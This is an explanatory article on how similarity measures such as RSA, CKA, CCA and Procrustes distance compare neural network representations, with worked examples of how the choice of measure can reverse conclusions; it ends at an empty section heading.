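# How the Choice of Similarity Measure Can Reverse Conclusions About the Inside of a Neural Network

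## Comparing the internal activity of two neural networks

Representational similarity is how closely two systems' internal patterns of activity match when the systems receive the same inputs. The systems may be two artificial neural networks, one network at two stages of training, or a network and a brain. An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units, each of which outputs a number. The numbers that one layer produces in response to an input, such as an image or a sentence, form that layer's representation of the input. A similarity measure is any rule that turns two systems' representations of the same inputs into one score. Researchers can choose from many such measures, and different measures can favour different models on the same data.

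### Why units do not pair off

Comparing two networks unit by unit is difficult, partly because the order of the units in a layer is arbitrary. Shuffling the units, and their outgoing connections to match, gives a network that computes exactly the same thing. Yet Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021) point out in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* that subtracting the original network's activity from the shuffled one's, entry by entry, would still give a large difference.

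Two networks can differ in more than the order of their units. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) compared four image-recognition networks with the same design and almost the same accuracy (58.65% to 58.84%), each trained from different random starting values. They matched each unit in one network with the unit in another whose activity correlated with it most. The best pairs correlated at nearly 1 and the worst at about 0.3, so some units had no real counterpart. One explanation they offer is that one network may use six units for a family of related patterns, such as human faces, where another uses five, so a one-to-one pairing leaves one unit unmatched. They also found that groups of units in different networks cover the same small space of patterns, but with different individual directions inside it.

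Units in language models match even less well across training runs. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, counted pairs of units that were each other's best match across two training runs of the same Pythia model (Pythia is a family of open language models). At 14 million parameters, 517 of 3,072 units (17%) had such a partner, compared with 5,178 of 98,304 (5%) at 410 million. The rule sets no minimum correlation, so even some of these pairs may be only weakly correlated. They explain the result using superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has units and therefore mixes several features in one unit. In their model, the most important features each get a nearly dedicated unit that recurs from run to run, while the rest mix in ways that differ between networks.

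### The activation matrix

To compare two networks, we can give both the same inputs and record each layer's activity in an activation matrix, a table with one row per input and one column per unit. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2025) bases its survey of the field on this matrix. Each row belongs to the same input in both networks' matrices, but the columns need not correspond or even be equal in number. We can therefore compare how the two networks arrange the inputs, for instance whether both place a cat near a dog and far from a truck.

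An invented example with four inputs and two units per network is enough to show the operations that the measures share.

| Input | A, unit 1 | A, unit 2 | A centred, unit 1 | A centred, unit 2 | B centred, unit 1 | B centred, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 8 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| dog | 8 | 1 | 3 | −1 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| car | 2 | 3 | −3 | 1 | −2.6 | −1.8 |
| truck | 2 | 1 | −3 | −1 | −1 | −3 |

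**Centring** means subtracting each column's average from its values (the averages are 5 and 2 for network A). This removes each unit's baseline activity and keeps only the differences between inputs. After centring, unit 1 of network A separates animals from vehicles, and unit 2 separates the smaller of each pair from the larger.

**The Gram matrix** holds the inner product of every pair of rows, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. In network A, the inner product of cat and dog is 3×3 + 1×(−1) = 8. It is −8 for cat and car, −10 for cat and truck, and 10 for each input with itself. The Gram matrix has one row and one column per input, so a layer of 300 units and a layer of 4,000 have Gram matrices of the same size.

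Network B's numbers look nothing like network A's. The size unit of network A correlates at only −0.41 and 0.24 with the two units of network B, so a search for matching units would find no partner for it. But the Gram matrices are identical (for cat and dog in B, 1×2.6 + 3×1.8 is again 8), because B is A after a **rotation** of about 53 degrees. A rotation turns the whole cloud of points rigidly, which preserves every distance and inner product. **Rescaling**, which multiplies all activity by one number, changes the size of the cloud but not its shape. Doubling all the activity in A would multiply each entry of the Gram matrix by four and keep their proportions the same. A measure is invariant to such a change if the change doesn't affect its score.

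**Principal components** are the perpendicular directions along which the points spread, ordered from most variance to least. In network A they coincide with the units, with a variance of 9 in the animal–vehicle direction and 1 in the size direction. The list (9, 1) is the **variance spectrum**. Network B has the same spectrum, but its first principal component combines both units. Stretching a single direction, unlike rescaling all directions equally, can change the relative distances between points. If someone tripled unit 2 of network A, the spectrum would become (9, 9), and the cat, which used to be three times as far from the car as from the dog, would be equally far from both. This would change the arrangement of the points without adding or removing information.

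**A linear probe** is a linear classifier or regression trained to predict one property from a weighted sum of a layer's unit activities. In the example, a probe for size uses the weights 0 and 1 in network A and −0.8 and 0.6 in network B. It is correct on all four inputs in both networks, although size accounts for only a tenth of the variance. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare probes to thermometers because they can measure a network at many points without affecting it. An accurate probe does not prove that training put the property there. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, they found that random, untrained layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

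The geometric similarity of two networks' activity is related to what linear probes can decode from it. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey and Lipshutz, 2024) proves that several popular similarity measures equal the average agreement between the best linear readouts of two systems across a range of possible tasks. This average can be high even when the readouts agree poorly on a particular task.

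### From connectionism to machine learning

The idea of comparing relations between inputs goes back to psychology, where Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman used it in 1970. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore later objected that nobody could ever tell whether two neural networks with different units represented their inputs in the same way. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, answered by applying this idea to neural networks. They computed the distances between all pairs of inputs inside each network and correlated the two lists. In small networks trained to sort light spectra into five colours, those that received the same input code but started from different random weights correlated above 0.87. Neuroscientists had the same problem matching a model's units to a brain scanner's channels, and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed the same solution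 in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), which gave the method its name, RSA. Machine learning got its own standard tool when Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced centered kernel alignment (CKA) in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. CKA compares centred Gram matrices, and it could match corresponding layers of networks with different random starts, where earlier measures had failed. Alex Williams notes in The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* that the literature now contains well over 30 methods.

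### What researchers conclude from the scores

Researchers almost always use a similarity score to support some other claim, often that training changed a layer or left it alone. Alain and Bengio recount that Maithra Raghu and colleagues compared snapshots of a network during training with a finished network of the same design, and found that the early layers settled long before the later ones. *RL's Razor*, a 2025 study of why online reinforcement learning forgets less, uses CKA as one of its tools. Another common claim is that two models learned the same thing. Kornblith and colleagues asked whether this holds for networks that differ in their random initialization, architecture or training data.

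Neuroscientists use the scores to argue that a model resembles the brain. They compare several networks with recordings of neural activity and infer which network best captures, for example, visual perception. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) surveys this practice and related ones in psychology and machine learning. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues describe contradictory findings from RSA on how well deep networks match primate vision. Ranking networks also does not establish whether the best one is close to the brain, and *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) criticises the field for relying on such relative comparisons.

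Minyoung Huh and colleagues made the most ambitious claim in 2024 with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They proposed that models converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable, even when they differ in architecture or when one learns from images and the other from text. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reviews recent doubts about whether raw similarity scores are evidence for this convergence.

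### Three kinds of reversal

A reversal occurs when changing the similarity measure, or some other setting in the comparison, flips the conclusion, whether that is a ranking, a trend or a yes-or-no verdict.

Suppose a laboratory compares models P and Q with a brain recording. One measure gives P a score of 0.70 and Q a score of 0.60, while another gives P 0.35 and Q 0.45. This is a **ranking reversal**, and if the laboratory can study only one of the models, its choice will depend on which measure it uses. Even closely related measures can produce a reversal. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows mathematically why RSA and CKA should usually rise and fall together, and why they can still rank models differently, especially when a model contains redundant features.

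In a **trend reversal**, two measures disagree about how similarity changes across a series of comparisons. Suppose pairs of small, medium and large models score 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60 on one measure, and 0.31, 0.30 and 0.31 on another. Similarity increases with model size on the first measure but not on the second. Something like this has happened to the Platonic hypothesis. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) corrected the scores for the similarity that deeper and wider networks show by chance. The convergence in measures of overall geometry then largely disappeared, but agreement about which inputs are close neighbours remained.

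Silencing unit 2 of network A in the table, so that it always outputs zero, produces a **verdict reversal**. Linear CKA, on which 1 means a perfect match, gives 0.994 between the old layer and the new one, so most people would conclude that the layer hadn't changed. But cat and dog now have identical rows, and so do car and truck, so a probe for size that was perfect before can do no better than chance.

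Two similarity measures can give different scores without reversing a ranking. If one measure gives two models 0.90 and 0.80 and another gives them 0.50 and 0.40, both rank the first model higher. Similarity scores have no natural units, and each measure has its own range. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, measured these ranges in a case where the right answer is known, the acoustic arrangement of vowels in fifteen languages. The distance from an untrained network to a perfect score was about 0.50 on RSA, but only 0.33 and 0.17 on the two other measures. A gap of 0.05 between two models is therefore modest on RSA but substantial on the measure with the smallest range. They also distinguish choices that shift all systems' scores equally, which are harmless, from choices that shift some systems more than others, which can change a ranking.

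Whether two layers count as "the same" depends on a cut-off. Using one cut-off, such as 0.8, for every measure will produce contradictions that come only from differences in scale, so each measure needs its own threshold. Two measures may also assess different properties. Williams gives the example of prediction and geometry, where one network's activity may contain everything needed to reconstruct another's, even though the two networks organise that information differently. A low geometric score is then compatible with a high predictive score, and the two conflict only if both are cited as evidence for the same claim.

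Such a claim may well be about safety. A developer who has tested a language model thoroughly and then trained it a little further may want to know whether the old test results still apply, or whether a probe that monitors the model for signs of deception still works. A score of 0.99 between the old layers and the new would be a convenient reason to skip the retesting, but the comparison with the silenced unit also gave a score like that. If the property that matters for safety lies along a direction with little variance, it could vanish or move while barely changing the score. Which summaries of a network's geometry could support a decision like this, and what would a measure have to be sensitive to before anyone relied on it?

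## How the main similarity measures are computed

The main similarity measures differ in which changes to a representation leave the score unchanged. Two activation matrices, X and Y, illustrate this. X contains the activations of a layer's two units on four inputs, which form the corners of a square when plotted. Y is X with unit 2's activations multiplied by ten.

| Input | X, unit 1 | X, unit 2 | Y, unit 1 | Y, unit 2 |
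|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| b | 1 | −1 | 1 | −10 |
| c | −1 | 1 | −1 | 10 |
| d | −1 | −1 | −1 | −10 |

The units of X are uncorrelated, and each has a variance of 1. Y is X with unit 2 multiplied by ten, which raises that unit's variance to 100 and stretches the square into a long, thin rectangle. Y still contains all the information in X, since dividing unit 2 by ten restores X.

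### RSA

RSA starts with the distance between every pair of inputs in each system. Four inputs make six pairs, which fall into three groups here.

| Pairs | Squared distance in X | Squared distance in Y |
|---|---|---|
| a–c, b–d (differ in unit 1) | 4 | 4 |
| a–b, c–d (differ in unit 2) | 4 | 400 |
| a–d, b–c (differ in both) | 8 | 404 |

RSA then correlates the two lists of distances, usually with a rank correlation, which replaces each distance with its rank from smallest to largest. The result is 1 if the pairs have the same order in both systems. In the example it is 0.87, because some distances that are equal in X differ in Y. Since only the order counts, stretching unit 2 by 1% would also give 0.87. An ordinary (Pearson) correlation of the squared distances takes their sizes into account and gives 0.51.

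The two correlations can agree much better than this when there are many inputs. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) used both to study how people's brains respond to scenes, and the strength of alignment in each brain region hardly changed between them (r = 0.99).

The choice of distance can matter more. *Contrasting action and posture coding with hierarchical deep neural network models* defines the distance between two inputs as 1 minus the correlation of their activity across units. According to Klabunde and colleagues, the original version of RSA also used correlations here. Computing a correlation subtracts each input's average over the units, and a rotation changes that average. Network B from the previous section is a rotated copy of network A, but with this distance (on the centred values) the cat is closest to the dog in A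 and to the car in B, and the RSA score between the two networks is −0.5. The example is extreme because the networks have only two units. In a layer with thousands of units, the average is one direction among thousands, so the effect is usually much smaller.

### Linear CKA

Linear CKA compares Gram matrices instead of distances. After centring, it multiplies the matching entries of the two matrices, adds up the products, and divides the total by both matrices' Frobenius norms. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) describes the result as essentially the angle between the two Gram matrices, though strictly it is the cosine of that angle.

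The same number also comes from comparing units. XᵀY is the table of covariances between every unit of X and every unit of Y, apart from a constant factor that cancels out. Writing ‖M‖ for the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries,

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

In the example, XᵀY has 1 and 10 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so CKA = (1² + 10²) / (√(1² + 1²) × √(1² + 100²)) = 101 / 141.4 = 0.71. Stretching unit 2 further would never bring the score below 0.707, because X still has half of its variance along the line that Y approaches. A score of 0.71 is therefore near the minimum that stretching unit 2 can produce, although it may look like a fairly good match.

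Rotating or uniformly rescaling a representation leaves linear CKA unchanged. Other versions of CKA replace the inner product with a different kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The most common is the RBF kernel, which decreases with distance at a rate set by a bandwidth. Gröger and colleagues note that a small bandwidth emphasises local structure over global geometry. They also note that the usual estimate of CKA is too high when there are few inputs, a bias that a corrected estimator avoids.

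### Procrustes distance and NBS

Procrustes distance is what remains of the difference between X and Y after rotating one to fit the other as well as possible (reflections count as rotations here). Trying out rotations is unnecessary, because a standard matrix decomposition gives the best one directly. It breaks XᵀY into pairs of directions, one from each system, and the strengths with which they vary together, called singular values. Writing s(M) for the sum of a table's singular values,

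Procrustes distance = √(‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2s(XᵀY))

In the example, the singular values are 1 and 10. Averaged over the inputs, the distance is √(2 + 101 − 22) = 9, which is how far each point moved along unit 2.

The angular form first removes differences in overall size:

angular Procrustes distance = arccos( s(XᵀY) / (‖X‖ × ‖Y‖) )

Here this is arccos(11 / √(2 × 101)) = arccos(0.77), or about 39 degrees.

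The two forms can rank the same candidates in opposite orders. Let Z be a copy of X with the activity of both units multiplied by ten. The Procrustes distance from X is 12.7 to Z and 9 to Y, so Y is the closer match by this measure. The angular distance from X to Z is zero, so Z is the closer match by that one. Which measure is right depends on whether the overall size of the activity is meaningful in the systems being compared.

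NBS looks quite different on paper. It works on the Gram matrices K of the two systems and needs no rotation at all:

NBS = tr[(√K_X K_Y √K_X)^½] / √(tr K_X × tr K_Y)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and √K is the matrix that gives K when multiplied by itself. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023), in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations*, proved that with centred data this is exactly the cosine of the angular Procrustes distance, 0.77 in the example. Their proof also gives a version of Procrustes distance for layers of different widths, with the same result as padding the narrower layer with silent units.

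### Regression, CCA and SVCCA

A regression score is the share of one system's variance that a linear map from the other can reproduce:

R² = 1 − ‖X − YB‖² / ‖X‖²

where B is the best-fitting table of weights. In the stretched example R² is 1.00 in both directions, since B can multiply or divide unit 2 by ten. In general the direction matters. When the previous section silenced the size unit of network A, the old layer could still predict the new one perfectly (1.00), but the new layer could predict only 0.90 of the old one's variance.

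Researchers who compare models with brains usually add a penalty on large weights (ridge regression) and test the fit on held-out data. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (Cloos, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a penalty strength of 100 by default. The penalty makes the score depend on the scale of the predictor. If the four inputs in the example each occurred 25 times and no data were held out, a standard ridge penalty of that strength would lower the score from 1.00 to 0.87 for predicting X from Y, and to 0.75 for predicting Y from X.

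CCA treats the two systems symmetrically. It finds a weighted sum of X's units and a weighted sum of Y's units that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds the next best pair, uncorrelated with the ones before, and repeats this until it has one pair for each dimension of the narrower system. The score is the average of these correlations or of their squares. In the example, both correlations are 1, so the score is 1.00.

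Williams and colleagues show that CCA amounts to whitening both representations (giving every direction the same variance) and then solving the Procrustes problem. Whitening turns Y's rectangle back into a square before the comparison, and this alone explains why CCA gives 1.00 and NBS gives 0.77. They also define a family of distances with partial whitening, which lets a researcher choose any point between CCA and Procrustes distance.

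Whitening magnifies directions with very little variance, which may be mostly noise. To avoid this, SVCCA discards the smallest principal components and applies CCA to the rest, usually keeping enough components to cover 99% of the variance. In Y, unit 2 accounts for 100/101 of the variance, or 99.01%, so SVCCA would discard unit 1. The score is still 1.00, because what remains of Y correlates perfectly with a direction in X.

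### Nearest neighbours and leading components

The mutual k-nearest-neighbour score uses even less of the geometry than RSA. For each input, it lists the k closest other inputs in each system, counts how many appear on both lists, and divides by k. The score is the average over all inputs. For example, one system might arrange the inputs in a large square grid, and the other might stretch that grid tenfold in one direction. With k = 4, a point away from the edges of the original grid has one neighbour on each of its four sides. In the stretched grid, its four nearest neighbours all lie in a row along the other direction, two on each side. Two of the original four remain, which gives 0.5. Klabunde and colleagues define a variant that divides by the number of different inputs on the two lists combined, which is six here and gives 0.33.

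Other comparisons look only at the leading principal components. Kornblith and colleagues plotted the inputs along the first two components of an intermediate layer in two networks with different random starts, and the two plots looked alike. To put a number on this, take each system's k leading components, record where every input falls along them, and rescale each component to length 1. Calling the resulting tables U and V,

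overlap = ‖UᵀV‖² / k

This is 1 if both sets of components describe the same differences between inputs, and 0 if they have nothing in common.

With k = 2 the stretched example scores 1. With k = 1 the result is arbitrary because X's two directions have equal variance, so either could come first. The overlap with Y's first component would be 1 if unit 2 had slightly more variance in X, and 0 if unit 1 did. A conclusion that rests on a few leading components therefore needs a clear gap in variance between the last component included and the first left out. Cloos and colleagues avoid the cut-off by measuring how well Y predicts each principal component of X separately. This gives one score per component instead of a single overall score, but it shows where two systems differ.

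### What a score should ignore

So far Y has contained everything in X. Now suppose we replace unit 1 of Y with noise that has the same variance of 1 but is unrelated to either unit of X. Y then contains only half of what X represents.

| Measure | Y stretched, nothing lost | Y stretched, unit 1 replaced by noise |
|---|---|---|
| CCA | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Regression, predicting X from Y | 1.00 | 0.50 |
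| Regression, predicting Y from X | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| SVCCA (99% of variance) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RSA, rank correlation | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| RSA, Pearson correlation | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| NBS | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Linear CKA gives the same score to two decimals whether Y has lost half of X's content or none of it, partly because it gives most of its weight to the direction with the most variance. SVCCA also misses the loss because it discards unit 1 in both cases. CCA and the prediction of X from Y show the loss clearly. The rank version of RSA changes the most, but this result is fragile. There are so few pairs that the score falls to zero just because squared distances of 404 and 400 swap places.

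CCA looks like the best choice on this evidence, and a good argument supports it. If an invertible linear map changes a layer's activity, the next layer's weights can undo the change exactly, so the network's output stays the same. Maithra Raghu and colleagues, who introduced SVCCA, therefore argued that a similarity measure should be unaffected by such maps.

Kornblith and colleagues' most basic objection is that a measure which ignores every invertible linear map stops working when a layer has as many independent units as there are inputs. A linear map can then turn any such layer into any other, so all of them must get the same score. With four inputs, three independent units are enough once the columns are centred, and CCA would give a perfect score to any two such layers, even random ones. This can happen in practice, because some convolutional networks have layers with more units than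 there are training examples.

They also object that CCA ignores how much variance each direction carries. Variance matters because gradient descent, the usual training method, learns first along the directions in which its inputs vary most, so stretching a direction can change what a network later learns. Networks with different random starts also develop similar large principal components, but CCA would give the same score to two networks that match only in their large components as to two that match only in their small ones. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* adds that CCA is sensitive to small disturbances when variances are very unequal.

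Kornblith and colleagues also tested the measures on ten image-recognition networks that differed only in their random starting weights. For each layer, they looked for the most similar layer in another network, which ought to be the one at the same depth. Linear CKA identified that layer 99.3% of the time and linear regression 45.4%. SVCCA reached at most 15.1%, and CCA only 10.6% with squared correlations and 1.4% with unsquared ones. The RBF version of CKA scored 80.6% with a narrow bandwidth and 99.1% with one twice as wide. In Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, all the measures did reasonably well, and CCA with squared correlations was among the best, so CCA's failure depends partly on the kind of network. The test shows only whether a measure can recognise corresponding layers, and a measure that does this well can still miss a loss like the one in the table.

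Ignoring rotations can also be too permissive. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) points out that shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way counts as a rotation, so CKA is unaffected even though the shuffle destroys the images' spatial structure. For convolutional layers, Williams and colleagues propose a distance that allows rotations among the channels (the different filters applied at each position) but not among positions. Klabunde and colleagues give the example of word representations whose axes have fixed meanings, such as a scale from "dark" to "bright". Rotating these representations would change what each axis means.

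| Measure | Changes that leave the score the same | Symmetric? | Metric in the strict sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | Any invertible linear map of either system | Yes | After arccos (plain average) |
| Regression (no penalty) | Any invertible linear map of the predictor; rotation and uniform rescaling of the system it predicts | No | No |
| SVCCA | Rotation, uniform rescaling; other linear maps only if SVCCA keeps the same components | Yes | No |
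| Linear CKA | Rotation, uniform rescaling | Yes | After arccos |
| NBS | Rotation, uniform rescaling | Yes | After arccos |
| Angular Procrustes distance | Rotation, uniform rescaling | Yes | Yes |
| Procrustes distance | Rotation | Yes | Yes |
| RSA (Euclidean distances, rank correlation) | Anything that keeps the distances in the same order | Yes | No |
| Mutual k-nearest-neighbour score | Anything that keeps each input's k nearest neighbours | Yes | 1 minus the score obeys the triangle inequality, but zero means only that the neighbours match |
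| Overlap of k leading components | Rotation, uniform rescaling, and any stretch that leaves the same components in the lead | Yes | As √(1 − overlap), for the chosen components only |

None of these measures depends on the order of the units, because reordering them is a special case of a rotation.

### Why clustering needs the triangle inequality

The triangle inequality requires the distance from P to R to be no greater than the distance from P to Q plus the distance from Q to R. So if two models are both close to a third, they can't be far from each other. Clustering relies on this when it puts P and R in one group because both resemble Q.

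A similarity score that works well for single comparisons can violate the triangle inequality when converted to a distance. Suppose P and R are each at an angular Procrustes distance of 30 degrees from Q and 60 degrees from each other. These angles satisfy the inequality because 30 + 30 = 60. With 1 − NBS as the distance, however, P and R are each 0.13 from Q but 0.50 from each other, which is almost twice the sum of the other two distances.

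Williams and colleagues looked for such violations in real data, using a distance equivalent to 1 − NBS. Among 48 regions of the mouse brain, 17 of the 1,128 pairs were involved in at least one violation. Among the first layers of a large collection of image-recognition networks, about 10% of 100,000 sampled pairs were. RSA with rank correlation produced violations in 14 of the brain pairs. When they grouped the brain regions into a tree by similarity, the tree based on the proper angular distance differed from the one based on 1 − NBS, with a similarity of about 85%.

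Taking the arccos of CKA or NBS fixes the problem by converting the cosine of an angle into the angle itself. This can't change which of two models is closer to a brain in a single comparison, since a higher cosine always means a smaller angle, but it can change the ranking when averaging over several comparisons. Suppose model P has NBS scores of 0.99 and 0.40 in two brain regions, and model Q has 0.72 in both. Q has the higher average score (0.72 against 0.70), but P has the smaller average angle (37 degrees against 44), because the arccos gives more weight to differences near a perfect match.

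### Measures that are nearly the same

Some measures with different names and histories are almost one measure. Williams (2024), in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis*, showed that RSA and CKA largely coincide once RSA includes a centring step. The reason is that distances and inner products contain nearly the same information. The squared distance between inputs i and j is

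D_ij = K_ii + K_jj − 2K_ij

where K is the Gram matrix. Centring the rows and columns of D removes the first two terms, which each depend on only one input, and leaves −2 times the centred Gram matrix. The factor of −2 cancels when we compare two systems, so the cosine between their centred distance tables is exactly linear CKA.

The exact result holds only for squared Euclidean distances compared by cosine, so it doesn't cover rank correlation. It also requires centring. In the stretched example, the cosine between the two distance tables is 0.87 without centring and 0.71 with it, which matches CKA. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, gives a more extreme example with three inputs in two dimensions. CKA is zero there, but the uncentred score is about 1/3, the lowest possible for three points in two dimensions. Williams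 leaves open whether RSA should always include centring.

In the brain study of scene perception, ordinary RSA and CKA correlated at 0.91 across regions. But CKA gave higher alignment than RSA in the lateral occipitotemporal cortex, a higher visual area, and lower alignment in early visual areas. A study of those regions could therefore reach different conclusions depending on the measure.

NBS and CKA can give quite different scores, although their formulas are similar. Both use the singular values of XᵀY and divide by the sizes of the two systems, but NBS adds up the singular values and CKA adds up their squares. Harvey and colleagues derived loose limits on how far apart the two scores can be. If both systems have ten independent directions and their CKA is 0.5, their NBS could be anywhere from 0.22 to 1. In Harvey and colleagues' simulations, the scores sometimes differed by a factor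 of two or three, and they conclude that researchers shouldn't treat the measures as interchangeable.

Measures with the same name can differ too. Cloos and colleagues collected about 100 similarity measures from 14 software packages and found that names and implementations vary. *Platonic representation of foundation machine learning interatomic potentials*, which compares models of the forces between atoms, uses a "Procrustes score" equal to 1 minus the squared Procrustes distance divided by the total variance of both systems. If both systems are first scaled to the same overall size, this score equals NBS. Without that scaling, the score for X and the stretched Y is 0.21 instead of 0.77.

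Alex Williams argues in an essay for The Transmitter that no single number can capture the similarity of two brains, or of a brain and a model, and recommends reporting several. He objects to ranking models on a single leaderboard and to inventing new measures that barely differ from existing ones. He prefers proper metrics because they let researchers place all the systems in one space and cluster them.

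His advice works best when the chosen measures ignore different things. Using both linear CKA and centred RSA with squared distances would be redundant. Combining angular Procrustes distance with regression in both directions is much more informative. In the stretched example, they give 39 degrees and two perfect predictions, which shows that the layer changed shape but lost nothing. When noise replaces unit 1, the angle grows only to 45 degrees, but the score for predicting X from Y falls to 0.50.

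## How much weight each measure gives to high-variance directions

Linear CKA squares the singular values that NBS adds up, so high-variance directions count for far more in CKA than low-variance ones. This is the main reason the two measures disagree.

### Damaging one component at a time

Cloos and colleagues worked out the effect using a dataset X, whose principal components have variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on, and a damaged copy of it. In the copy, they replaced the inputs' positions along some of the components with random noise of the same variance. The copy has the same variance spectrum as X, but the replaced components carry no information about the inputs.

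Written in terms of the principal components, the covariance table between X and the copy is very simple. A component that survived has its own variance λ on the diagonal. A replaced component has roughly zero there, because noise is unrelated to X, and all the other entries are roughly zero too. So the singular values are just the variances of the surviving components. Since both systems have the same spectrum, the formulas from the previous section reduce to

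CKA ≈ (sum of λ² over the kept components) / (sum of λ² over all components)

NBS ≈ (sum of λ over the kept components) / (sum of λ over all components)

The noise will correlate slightly with X by chance, but this error shrinks as the number of inputs grows. Cloos and colleagues checked the formulas on five sets of recordings from monkeys, replacing one component at a time. As predicted, CKA fell with the square of the replaced component's variance, and NBS fell in proportion to the variance itself.

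If a component is silenced instead of replaced with noise, the copy has less total variance, so each score becomes the square root of the value given by its formula. In the first section, the variances were 9 and 1, so silencing the size unit gave a score of √(81/82) = 0.994. NBS would have been √(9/10) = 0.95.

Harvey and colleagues also relate CKA to NBS by taking the matrix square root of both Gram matrices before computing CKA. The result is never higher than NBS. In the noise example the two are equal, because the square root turns each squared variance into the variance itself.

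### A ranking that flips

Suppose a reference system has ten principal components, one with a variance of 4 and nine with a variance of 1. Candidate A keeps the large component and replaces the nine small ones with noise, while Candidate B does the reverse.

| Measure | What it adds up over the kept components | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Squared variance | 16/25 = 0.64 | 9/25 = 0.36 |
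| NBS | Variance | 4/13 = 0.31 | 9/13 = 0.69 |
| Regression (no penalty) | Variance | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| CCA | 1 for each component | 0.10 | 0.90 |

CKA ranks A first, and the other three measures rank B first. This disagreement doesn't come from sampling or programming errors, and both candidates are compared with the same reference on the same inputs. Which candidate is the better match depends on what the components are for. If the large component separates animals from vehicles and only that distinction matters, A is the better match. B is better if the nine small components each carry something that later layers use, because A has lost nearly all the information those layers use.

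With one component of variance v and n components of variance 1, CKA gives A the higher score when v² is greater than n, and NBS does so when v is greater than n. The two measures therefore disagree when v is between √n and n, which means between 3 and 9 for nine small components and between 10 and 100 for a hundred.

If the large variance rises from 4 to 10, A's NBS becomes 10/19 = 0.53 and B's becomes 0.47, so both measures rank A first and the ranking reversal disappears. But A's CKA is now 100/109 = 0.92, which many people would read as a close match, even though A has lost nine of the ten components and 47% of the variance. This is a verdict reversal, which is arguably more dangerous than a ranking reversal because a researcher with only one candidate has no odd ranking to notice.

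NBS also weights directions by variance, but less heavily than CKA. *Geometric Stability* (2026) deletes leading components from synthetic data whose variances fall off as 1, 1/4, 1/9, ..., and Procrustes responds much as CKA does. When such a spectrum is long, the first component has about 61% of the variance and 92% of the squared variance, so deleting it severely affects both measures. They differ mainly in how they respond to changes in the smaller components.

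### How steep real spectra are

Some language models have much steeper spectra than the one in the example. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) counted the principal components needed to account for most of the variance in each layer. In models with very large activations in their middle layers, one or two components accounted for 50 to 90% of the variance. Activations in one such model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, reached about 8,000. Models with smaller activations, such as Llama-3-8B and OLMo-1124-7B, where the peak was 30 to 40, needed hundreds of components at every depth.

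If one component has 90% of the variance, CKA will be at least 0.988 even if we replace everything else with noise. If one component has half the variance and the other half is spread evenly over a hundred components, replacing those hundred with noise leaves CKA at 0.99 and NBS at 0.50. So a CKA of 0.99 means quite different things in Qwen2.5-1.5B and in Llama-3-8B.

One remedy is to remove the dominant directions first. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), which compares a language model's activity on clean and altered text, ranks the dimensions of the activation matrix by their variance on the clean text and drops the top five from both matrices before computing CKA. This makes sense if those dimensions are an uninteresting by-product of the architecture, but it gives whatever they contain zero weight. If we dropped the large component in the example, A would score 0 and B would score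 1, which is as one-sided as before. And because the remedy removes individual units, it would not remove a dominant direction that is spread over many units.

A large component can also make CKA too low. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows mathematically how this happens when a system contains a rotated copy of another system plus strong noise that is irrelevant to the task. As the noise grows, CKA falls to at most about √(k/P), where k is the number of dimensions in the original and P the number of inputs, even though the copy is still intact. For a simple version in our example, we can add one unrelated component with a variance of 20 to a perfect copy of the reference (variances 4 and nine 1s). CKA between the reference and this copy is only 0.24, well below the 0.64 of candidate A, which lost nine of its ten components.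 Even so, a regression would predict the reference from the copy perfectly.

Variance can also depend on how many units carry a feature. *Contravariance Theory* gives a construction with two features and two networks. One network has M units for the first feature and one for the second, and the other has the reverse. The next layer's weights compensate for the duplicates, so both networks compute the same function, and an invertible linear map takes one layer to the other. Linear CKA between the layers is 2M/(M² + 1), which is 0.20 for M = 10 and 0.02 for M = 100. NBS falls more slowly, from 0.57 to 0.20. A feature's complexity and the order in which features are learned can also affect its variance in a trained network, so small variance is poor evidence that a feature is unimportant.

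### Which network is most like a monkey's brain?

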